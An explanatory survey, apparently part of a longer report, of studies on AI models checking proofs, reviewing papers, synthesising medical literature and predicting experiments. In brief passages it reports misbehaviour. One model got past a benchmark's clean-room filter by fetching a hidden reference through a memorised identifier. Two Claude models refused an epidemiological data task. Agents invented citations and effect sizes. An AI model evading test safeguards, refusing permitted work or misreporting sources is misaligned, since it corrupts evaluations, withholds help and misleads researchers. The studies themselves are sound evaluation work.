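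### What an acceptance is worth

Someone who uses a model to check proofs wants to know how likely an accepted proof is to be valid. This depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the checker. Suppose a share *p* of the submitted proofs are valid, and the checker accepts a share *a* of valid proofs and rejects a share *r* of invalid ones. The chance that an accepted proof is valid is

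*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

If half of 1,000 proofs are valid, GPT-5.5's rates imply that it accepts about 395 valid proofs and 134 invalid ones, so about 75% of the proofs it accepts are valid. If only a tenth are valid, it accepts about 79 valid proofs and 240 invalid ones, so only about 25% of the proofs it accepts are valid. Here are the same calculations for three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the open models on VerifierBench.

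| | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Accepted proof is valid, if half are | Accepted proof is valid, if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% | 15% |

A batch with so few valid proofs is realistic for hard problems. Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, for example, were right even less often. If a tenth of the proofs are valid, a proof that GPT-5.5 rejects is invalid about 97% of the time, so the model is more useful for discarding bad proofs than for confirming good ones.

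These figures are probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had a smaller model check each candidate several times, dropped the easy cases and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, reports better results. It counts a proof as correct if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs accept it. One of the benchmark's creators reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. However, by the Wilson formula, this result is compatible with as few as 72% of accepted proofs being correct in the long run, and GPT-5.5 had already worked on these proofs in exchanges with a checker.

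Checking a proof is also much easier with a correct solution to compare it to, which a referee of new research doesn't have. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a weaker model is good enough for pass/fail grading of olympiad proofs when given a correct solution.

Expert graders disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts marked 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts that closely, so experts were still ahead on this task. The study didn't measure how often specialists accept invalid research proofs.

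### Stricter ways of checking

The simplest remedy is to run a checker several times and accept a proof only if every pass accepts it. Kong and colleagues did this with a model they had trained on about 2,000 expert assessments. On 94 proofs held out from training, requiring all eight passes to accept a proof raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. At the eight-pass rates, if a tenth of submitted proofs were valid, 37% of accepted proofs would be valid.

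Eight passes helped less than one might expect. If their mistakes had been independent, almost no invalid proofs would have survived all eight, and only about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) would have. Both acceptance rates fell much less than that, so the passes must mostly have made the same mistakes. More runs of the same model do little to catch an error that it consistently misses.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) made the model write out each step in more detail instead. For every step, the model lists what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from the literature and what is trivial. It may approve a step only after proving or citing every outside result, and it may call a step flawed only if it points to a specific problem, such as a false statement. A proof also fails if the model gets stuck on a step for too long.

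Sun tested this procedure on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's February problems. It correctly judged all 10 flawed proofs and 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected the other three because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One, for example, assumed that a certain group was linear, as is normal in that field. GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, correctly judged about 8 of the flawed proofs and 8 of the valid ones. Checking sentence by sentence gave 9 and 9, the same total as Sun's method, so the extra structure made the method more cautious but no more accurate overall.

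Contamination is a serious concern with such a small public set. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when Sun merely told it to find flaws, perhaps because it had learned from online discussions of First Proof.

Barkallah and colleagues tried a compromise between prose and Lean. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, then checks them one at a time. They tested this on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. Even after eight runs, a small model missed roughly 40% of the errors, though it found more than it did by reading the papers directly. It also flagged several other problems per paper, some of which may have been real errors the authors never reported.

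A second test used 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors with one run of the modular method and 54% by direct reading. With either method, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Because the referees' reports were the answer key, the model could at best match them.

### How many errors referees find

Papers in most fields contain more than proofs, and researchers usually test reviewers of such papers by planting errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes an experiment with nine major errors planted in each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 referees from the medical journal *BMJ* reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a similar experiment in which nearly a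 quarter of referees found one error or none. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper in 1998, and no referee found more than five.

Models do better in recent tests of the same kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made these errors harder to find after the models caught nearly all of an easier first set.

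The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and reporting all measures. No system flagged the possibility that the researchers had tried other measures and left them out, though a careful psychologist might well have.

A rate of 71% is more than double the referees' average of about 30%, but the comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different and journals normally use more than one referee. If three referees each found a third of the errors independently, together they would find 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Real referees probably notice many of the same errors, so together they would find less than that. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many were wrong. A referee who raised 51 objections to every paper would also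 catch more errors, but the reports would be a burden to authors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. They had AI systems review these papers and, to measure false alarms, clean copies as well. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

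In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors and 76% of the mathematical ones, but only 18% of the cases where a paper misreported a source. Skepthical, the researchers' harness for opening and reading cited papers, found 47% of those cases. In machine learning, however, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Skepthical on citations, apparently because the models had already learned that literature better.

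Neither study had human referees review the same papers, so neither shows that models match them. The results do suggest that a good model finds more objective errors than a typical individual referee, but referees also judge whether a question was worth asking. The newest OpenAI model in both studies, and in VerifierBench, is GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra may well be better, since it found mistakes in physicists' own solutions in TheoPhysEval, but that finding doesn't measure how often it catches errors.

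### Errors that people had missed

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes researchers actually make. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, avoided this problem by running a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, and most of the rest were minor, such as typos in formulas. Every paper had already passed peer review, so referees had either missed these mistakes or not bothered to mention them. But the checker found only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in their own papers.

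Authors can also use such a checker before submission. In late 2025 Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool, built on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes an author whose proof was entirely incorrect because of a simple bug that the team had overlooked for months.

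Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 124 STOC authors for *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. About 12% said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Nearly all said they would use it again, although only 56% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Among other faults, it sometimes declared correct proofs wrong. Authors could recognize these mistakes because they knew their own work, but an editor outside the specialty could not easily do so. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a later trial on about 4,500 papers for the machine-learning conference ICML, in which 35% of authors with theoretical results reported significant gaps. Both surveys covered only authors who chose to respond.

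Google's researchers also tested a newer version on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in a single reading. The full tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, found 90%. The test counted only errors found, so it doesn't show how many false alarms there were.

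In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave AI systems a task closer to a referee's. In May and June 2026, he asked them to check key results in four published papers, each with an error he had helped to identify or correct. The hardest error was in Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations and had stood for over 40 years. Every system's first answer was that the result was correct or essentially correct. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro recognised the gap only after Toda questioned the specific step. After several more prompts, it produced a different counterexample from the published one, with a full proof.

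Toda had switched off web search and memory for that session, but a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025, so it may have been in the model's training data. If the model had been drawing on that draft, though, its first answer probably would not have endorsed the result.

Toda's conclusion that no model found a true error without substantial human guidance fits Tirole's paper but is too strong for two of the others. When Toda only asked about a 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota, ChatGPT Pro immediately found the error and supplied a corrected proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. It also found gaps in a 2019 proof by Stachurski and Toda from a single prompt. Corrections to both proofs had been public for years, and each prompt named the proposition to check, so these successes don't show that the model would have found the errors in an unfamiliar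 paper.

Human reviewers also did poorly on these papers. Ten referees and advisers at four journals assessed the 2019 paper, and as far as Toda could tell, none of them had read the proof.

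## Finding and synthesising the literature

Scholars in every field need to know what others have already found. The most formal way to find out is a systematic review. A team searches for every study on a narrow question, selects those that meet set criteria, extracts their data, judges their quality and combines the results into a conclusion with citations. This often takes more than a year. Many of the best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Review teams record their decisions throughout, so researchers can compare AI with people at each step. An ordinary literature survey in history or philosophy leaves no such record, so most of the evidence on how AI compares with people comes from medicine and biology.

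### Searching

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), based mainly at Imperial College London, tested AI against a review that Niederer published in 2006. The review collected measurements of how tightly calcium binds to cardiac troponin C, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. The researchers asked seven literature-searching agents, five times each, to find up to 20 relevant papers from before 2005. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but found only 53.7% of the 19 papers behind the review's main table on average. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, an agent built for searching scientific literature, found 29.5%.

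Limited access explains part of this, since 37% of the real papers that the agents cited were not freely available, and an agent may well leave out a paper it can't open. The limit of 20 also left almost no room for relevant papers that the 2006 review had missed. A second expert might not have rebuilt the list exactly either, but nobody tested one. Even so, Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the papers when given identical instructions, a poor result for a step that is meant to be complete and repeatable.

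Finding one particular paper is a different skill. In *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 32 vague descriptions of papers with the obvious keywords removed, and Google's Gemini Deep Research identified 56% of the papers. The researchers had kept only descriptions that human annotators with search engines couldn't match to a paper within ten minutes, so the humans' score of zero is a result of that selection. The agents date from late 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

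Review teams run fixed queries on several databases and follow citations, rather than relying on anyone's sense of what looks relevant. Software can run the queries and follow the citations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an automated review of experiments on people working with AI. The review follows citations backwards and forwards from every paper it accepts, and repeats the search at each update. A paper that the queries miss can still be found if any accepted paper cites it.

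### Selecting

A database search can return thousands of records, nearly all of them irrelevant. Two measures of how well someone sorts them are recall, the share of relevant studies that they keep, and precision, the share of kept studies that are relevant. Recall usually matters more at this step, because a later reading of the full text can remove an irrelevant paper but can't restore a discarded one.

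*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares an AI workflow called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant records, against 81.7% for the researchers, and both wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant ones. At these rates, in a search that returned 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant, otto-SR would miss about 3 relevant records and the researchers about 18, and each would keep about 200 irrelevant ones.

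According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, for this step. Older models also did well. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries. On a set of 800 records, their best recall was 100%, against 77.5% for the best human result. The researchers had also used those records to choose their prompts, which gave the models an advantage.

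Newer results are harder to interpret because people disagree about which papers qualify. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports a test in which two researchers and a GPT-6 model independently sorted 87 biomedical records. The model agreed with each researcher more closely than the researchers agreed with each other. On 90 records about human–computer interaction, it agreed with one researcher more closely than the two agreed with each other, and with the other less closely. When a model agrees with people about as closely as they agree with each other, the level of agreement can't show whether it sorts papers better than they do.

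AI seems to match or exceed a trained research assistant at finding and synthesising literature, at least when someone has written clear criteria. But the published studies may overstate how dependable it is in practice. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a survey of such studies, found that they rarely documented safeguards outsiders could verify.

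### Extracting the data

Romanov and colleagues also tested extraction separately from search. They gave seven models 18 of the papers behind the 2006 review, along with detailed instructions from an expert. For each measurement, the models had to report two forms of the binding strength and five facts about the experiment: species, temperature, magnesium concentration, protein preparation and method. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of these items right, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 90.6%.

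The models found it harder to identify what a number described than to report the number. GPT-5.5 reported the binding strengths correctly 99.5% of the time, but the seven models together identified the protein preparation in only 80.7% of cases. A binding strength is usually printed somewhere in the paper, but to identify the preparation, a model has to work out whether the researchers measured an isolated protein, a larger complex or a muscle fibre with its membrane removed, and then match that preparation to the right one of several numbers. The answer may be in a brief methods section that uses 1980s terminology. In the hardest papers, the researchers had measured the same quantity in two ways, or the tables listed different constants from the text.

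The expert's instructions supplied some of this knowledge. When the models wrote their own instructions and applied them to eight of the papers, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by about five percentage points. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell most in identifying the measurement method, by 27.5 points.

The models' answers also revealed several errors in the expert dataset, including a wrong conversion factor and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. The researchers noticed these errors because nearly all the models gave the same answer, which differed from the published one. They then scored the models against the corrected data. As with the corrected answers in TheoPhysEval, this way of finding errors can't catch a mistake that the experts and the models share.

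Accuracy on the expected items also doesn't measure how much irrelevant data a model returns. For every measurement in the reference data, GPT-5.5 produced about 2.7 additional rows. These were real data from the papers but didn't answer the question, so a researcher would have to sort through them to find the roughly one row in four that was wanted.

Unlike the Imperial study, the Otto-SR study has a human baseline. Across 4,495 data points from seven reviews, Otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and graduate-level researchers 79.7%. Independent judges decided which answers were correct without knowing where each answer came from.

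Scores are much lower when one paper contains many similar records. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models against experts' reviews of diseases such as Ebola and Zika. It pairs each record from the model with the most similar expert record, compares their fields, and combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score:

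F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. No model averaged more than 0.67, and the best score for quantities such as fatality rates was 0.59, from GPT-5.2. A paper may give separate fatality rates for several age groups and towns, and attaching a correct rate to the wrong group creates a false record. The models were also older than those in the Imperial study and had to fill in more complicated forms. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how a second team of epidemiologists would have scored.

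Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, probably because work on dangerous pathogens triggered their safeguards, so they have no scores in this test. A model that refuses doesn't help a reviewer in that field, even if it could do the work.

### Appraising the evidence

Reviewers then judge how far to trust each study. In clinical research they use checklists for risk of bias, which include questions such as whether patients dropped out of a trial for reasons connected with the treatment. Otto-SR's judgements on 345 studies agreed closely with an adjudicated reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. The measure counts near misses as partial agreement and can be high when most studies receive the same grade. This part of the study didn't compare otto-SR with people.

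Romanov and colleagues compared models with people on the related task of deciding whether ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue) met 23 reporting standards. Two researchers with doctoral-level training agreed on 79.1% of the decisions. On average, the models agreed with one of them 83.9% of the time and with the other 78.2%, so the models disagreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers disagreed with each other. On standards for reporting how the tissue functioned, the two researchers agreed only half the time.

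Asking a model to make the same judgement several times helps to identify doubtful cases. Where the two researchers agreed, the model matched them 93.2% of the time if all five of its runs gave the same answer. If the runs split three to two, the majority answer matched them only 55.2% of the time, little better than chance. A review team could accept the unanimous answers and examine the rest.

A more basic part of appraisal is noticing when a paper doesn't belong in the review. One of the ten articles was a concept paper rather than an ordinary research report, and only Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being asked.

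### Redoing whole reviews

The otto-SR project also redid and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero per review. After people had checked the output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance. Christian Cao, who leads the project, said in a conference abstract with the same title that the work took two days and would normally take about 12 person-years.

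This is close to a trial of AI against human teams on full reviews, but the comparison was uneven. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original teams finished searching. Two people also reviewed every discrepancy, so the final analyses came from people and AI together. otto-SR automated only selection, extraction and appraisal, and the original teams had already chosen the questions. The test covered the pooled numbers, not the written conclusions.

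### Writing the conclusion

The written conclusion is the part of a review that doctors and policymakers read. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can produce it from the question alone. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each taken from a Cochrane review. An agent searches the web and writes a paragraph. A pipeline of language models then splits the agent's paragraph and the Cochrane review's conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information.

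The benchmark adapts precision and recall to facts. If the agent's conclusion contains *n* facts, of which the Cochrane review supports *s* and contradicts *c*, then

factual precision = (*s*/*n*) × (1 − *c*/*n*).

The second factor is an extra penalty for contradictions. Factual recall is the share of the Cochrane authors' facts that the agent's conclusion supports, and F1 combines precision and recall as before. Suppose an agent writes 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If its conclusion supports 4 of the Cochrane authors' 10 facts, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

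An agent with web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues test agents in a "clean room", where software filters out Cochrane pages, results with the review's title and anything published after the review. The rules have to be fixed regularly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, got past them by using a review's memorised identifier to fetch the text from another database.

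| F1 on SciConBench | Review within reach | Review hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |

The best score in the original clean-room test was 0.337, on 268 reviews. In the September 2026 round, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the other six new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. GPT-6.1 Sol's precision was almost the same as o3's (0.44), so its higher score came from covering more of the authors' facts. The two rounds used different reviews, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard now tests each new model on a fixed core set as well as on new reviews, which should make later comparisons more reliable.

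These scores are hard to interpret as a percentage of expert ability, because each question has only one reference conclusion. A true statement counts against an agent if the review doesn't contain it. Of the facts that o3 Deep Research produced in the clean room, the reviews supported 45.0% and contradicted 6.3%. The other 48.7% may include both errors and correct findings that Cochrane reviewers considered unimportant. A fact that contradicts a review isn't always wrong, since otto-SR's updates changed the significance of results in 3 of 12 Cochrane reviews.

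Experts also disagree about the marking. Two doctors gave the same label to 69% of the facts when judging precision and to 83% when judging recall, and a third doctor settled the differences. The model that does the marking agreed with each of the first two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. Labelling mistakes can raise or lower a score near 0.4, so they mostly make small differences between systems harder to detect. Near the top of the scale, they would mainly lower scores.

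Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane authors' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95. The marking therefore deducts little when the content is identical. But 0.95 is not a human baseline, because a second expert team working independently would choose different details and score lower, perhaps much lower, though nobody has measured the difference.

The agents still made mistakes that would count as errors against any reference. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found failures of synthesis in 18. Some agents described very uncertain evidence as if it were firm, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. In 6 of the 20 logs, agents failed to find or choose good sources. OpenEvidence, a commercial assistant for doctors, also made mistakes, even though it was tested without the clean room and could have retrieved the Cochrane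 review. It scored 0.522, and about half of its conclusions contradicted the review at least once.

The agents put far less work into each question than review teams do. In the clean room, o3 Deep Research made about 15 searches and page visits per question and cost 78 cents per question, while a Cochrane review can take more than two years. Otto-SR screened about 12,000 records per review on average. SciConBench is good evidence that a quick answer from an agent can't replace a systematic review, but it doesn't measure what the same models could do in a harness that worked through every step of a review.

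### When experts prefer the AI's answer

Results for OpenScholar seem to contradict this. OpenScholar is an open model that researchers at the University of Washington and the nonprofit institute Ai2 described in *Nature* in February 2026. It searches 45 million papers before answering a scientific question, and cites what it finds. The University of Washington reports that 16 scientists compared its answers with those of subject experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. When the team put GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, into the same system, the scientists preferred the AI's answers 70% of the time, compared with only 32% for GPT-4o on its own, so most of the advantage came from the search and citation system.

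Asking scientists which of two short answers they prefer tests something different from checking an answer against a systematic review. A scientist comparing two answers can see whether each is clear, relevant and well organised, but usually doesn't repeat the search and so doesn't notice a missing trial. SciConBench penalises the omission if the trial affected the review's conclusion. It also requires the right degree of certainty. If the review concluded that "the treatment may reduce pain, but the evidence is very uncertain", then "the treatment reduces pain" is wrong, even though it may read better.

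The two tests also used different human baselines. OpenScholar competed with answers by individual experts, while SciConBench uses conclusions that whole teams reached after a long review. An AI system could easily beat the individual experts and fall well short of the teams. OpenScholar's test is good evidence that AI could already match a specialist at explaining what the literature contains in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, but it doesn't show that AI can determine what the evidence as a whole implies.

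### Three kinds of citation error

AI systems became notorious for inventing sources. The University of Washington reports that GPT-4o made up 78 to 90% of its research citations, but that model dates from 2024 and the figure is out of date. Romanov and colleagues checked every paper that their seven agents cited and found that five agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had invented none. But 29% of GLM-5.2's citations and 45% of Qwen3.7-Plus's referred to papers that don't exist. Most of Qwen's remaining citations had the wrong authors, year or journal.

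Models also sometimes cite web links that don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from models of 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of links had probably never existed, since they were dead and a large web archive had no copy. In a second test across 32 fields, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. A program can easily check whether a source exists. Once three of the models could call a link-checking program and revise their answers, fewer than 1% of their links were dead.

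A real source can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. A link checker can't detect this, because doing so requires reading the source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They sampled sentences that needed a citation and checked each against the material its agent had received. In AI-Q, a leading system from Nvidia, the agent that assembles the final report made a mistake in 30.9% of its sentences. Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports began with this agent. About 31% of the errors that began there were claims that the agent's material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

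The same study suggests that AI systems make more errors when they synthesise several documents than when they summarise one. MS-Agent, another of the systems, made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences when summarising single documents, while AI-Q made mistakes in 62% of sentences when drawing on several at once. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. People misattribute claims too, and the University of Washington reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did.

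The remaining error is leaving out a relevant source. This is the hardest error to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong and only someone who knows the field will see that a paper is missing. The best systems are also still weakest here. Claude Opus 4.8 invented no citations in the Imperial study but missed nearly half of the papers it should have found. First Proof's referees also found the citations inadequate in most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions.

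## Designing experiments and predicting their results

Besides reviewing the literature, scholars in the experimental sciences have to run experiments, which takes several skills. Suppose a botanist notices that seedlings grow taller under red lamps than under blue ones. The cause may be the colour of the light, or it may be heat if the red lamps run warmer.

The botanist first has to choose an experiment that tells these explanations apart, such as growing both groups at the same temperature. The experiment then needs a workable protocol, with step-by-step instructions for the number of seedlings, the brightness of the lamps, the watering and the measurements. The botanist can also predict the result before sowing anything. Once the seedlings have grown, the botanist revises the explanation, for instance by rejecting colour as the cause if the difference between the groups has disappeared.

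Bayes' rule shows why the choice of experiment matters. For any result *R*,

odds of colour after *R* = odds of colour before *R* × P(*R* if colour is the cause) / P(*R* if warmth is the cause).

Suppose the botanist starts out thinking that colour and warmth are equally likely to be the cause. At equal temperatures, the red-lit seedlings have a 90% chance of being taller if colour is the cause and a 20% chance if warmth is. If they are taller, the probability that colour is the cause rises from 50% to about 82%. Repeating the original comparison with a thousand more seedlings would leave that probability near 50%, because both explanations predict the same result. So to choose a good experiment, the botanist has to work out what each explanation predicts.

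### Predicting results

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 AI models could predict experimental results, using 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The newest models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. The models also had no web search, which would have let them look up the papers.

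The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts answered questions in their own subfields, and three quarters of them had doctorates. Neither group did well. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would score 10 to 13%. Published experiments may be harder to predict than routine ones, since researchers have less reason to publish a result that everyone expected.

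The models and experts had similar average accuracy, but the experts were much better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

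This difference decides whether anyone can use the predictions to skip experiments. Let *p* be the chance that a prediction is right, *C* the cost of running the experiment and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong prediction. Skipping the experiment makes sense if the expected loss is smaller than the cost, or (1 − *p*)*L* < *C*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − *C*/*L*.

If the botanist's experiment takes three weeks and a wrong guess would waste twelve, skipping the experiment saves time on average only if *p*, the chance that the guess is right, is above 75%. An expert can skip the experiments in the most predictable group, where the expected loss is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 weeks, and run the others. With a model that is right 20% of the time at every level of confidence, the expected loss is always 9.6 weeks, so the botanist should run every experiment. Even a model that was right 60% of the time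 wouldn't help here if its confidence didn't indicate which predictions were right.

The experts' advantage covers only a minority of experiments. They can have put at most about a fifth of the questions in the group they rated most predictable, or their average accuracy would have been higher than 20%. Models were also more accurate on experiments that experts rated more predictable, so a laboratory could ask people which outcomes are predictable and let a model make the predictions. Models also had trouble judging what information was relevant. Background notes by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, while notes the models wrote usually lowered it.

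Newer models still have calibration problems, though of a different kind. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a particular drug makes a particular gene more active in one type of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 results from related experiments, then gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. They ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given a true and a false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time.

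Neither frontier model's probabilities were significantly more accurate than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A model can rank hypotheses well and still do no better than that. For example, a model that gives every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% ranks them perfectly, but with equal numbers of each its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25.

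The real models made a milder version of this mistake by giving probabilities that were too low. The test's design may partly explain this, because exactly half of the hypotheses were true, and a model that treated most such hypotheses as likely to fail would give low numbers. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

Training helped much more. Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by rewarding it for accurate probabilities. It became much better calibrated than the frontier models, and its rankings were at least as good. When choosing which experiment to run next, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Developers can therefore probably fix poor calibration, at least in areas where they have thousands of past results to train on.

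### Writing protocols

The evidence that AI has already overtaken experts is strongest for experimental protocols. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models outperform people with doctorates at writing protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments. Language models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were workable. On troubleshooting questions in biology, experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%.

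Models did less well on a test based on laboratory records. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Each task asked a model to suggest how to adapt a protocol or deal with a problem, and gave credit for each important consideration the model included. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

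| | UK AI Security Institute's troubleshooting questions | BenchBench-Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | questions that imitate common laboratory problems | changes that scientists made to published protocols |
| Newest models | October 2025 | mid-2026 |
| Marking | by language models | by a language model, using a list based on the scientist's change |
| Human experts' score | 38% in chemistry, 44% in biology | not measured |
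| Best model's score | almost 90% above the experts | 59.2% |

The two results are compatible, because Sivakumar and colleagues didn't give their tasks to human experts. If biologists had scored 44% on them too, Claude Opus 5 would be clearly ahead. The benchmark's creators also picked difficult tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles the small adjustments that make up most laboratory work. And a model could lose marks for a suggestion as good as the scientist's, because the scientist may have changed a protocol only when a chemical ran out. Reviewers with doctorates checked every task, which should have removed the worst such cases.

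The real records show a weakness that invented questions could miss. Models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from evidence, but did worse when they had to know which approach an experienced scientist would consider best. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal gives examples of answers that seem sensible on paper, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't. Singhal is president of Benchling, which sells laboratory software and wants to help companies improve AI for this kind of work, so he has an interest in pointing out this weakness.

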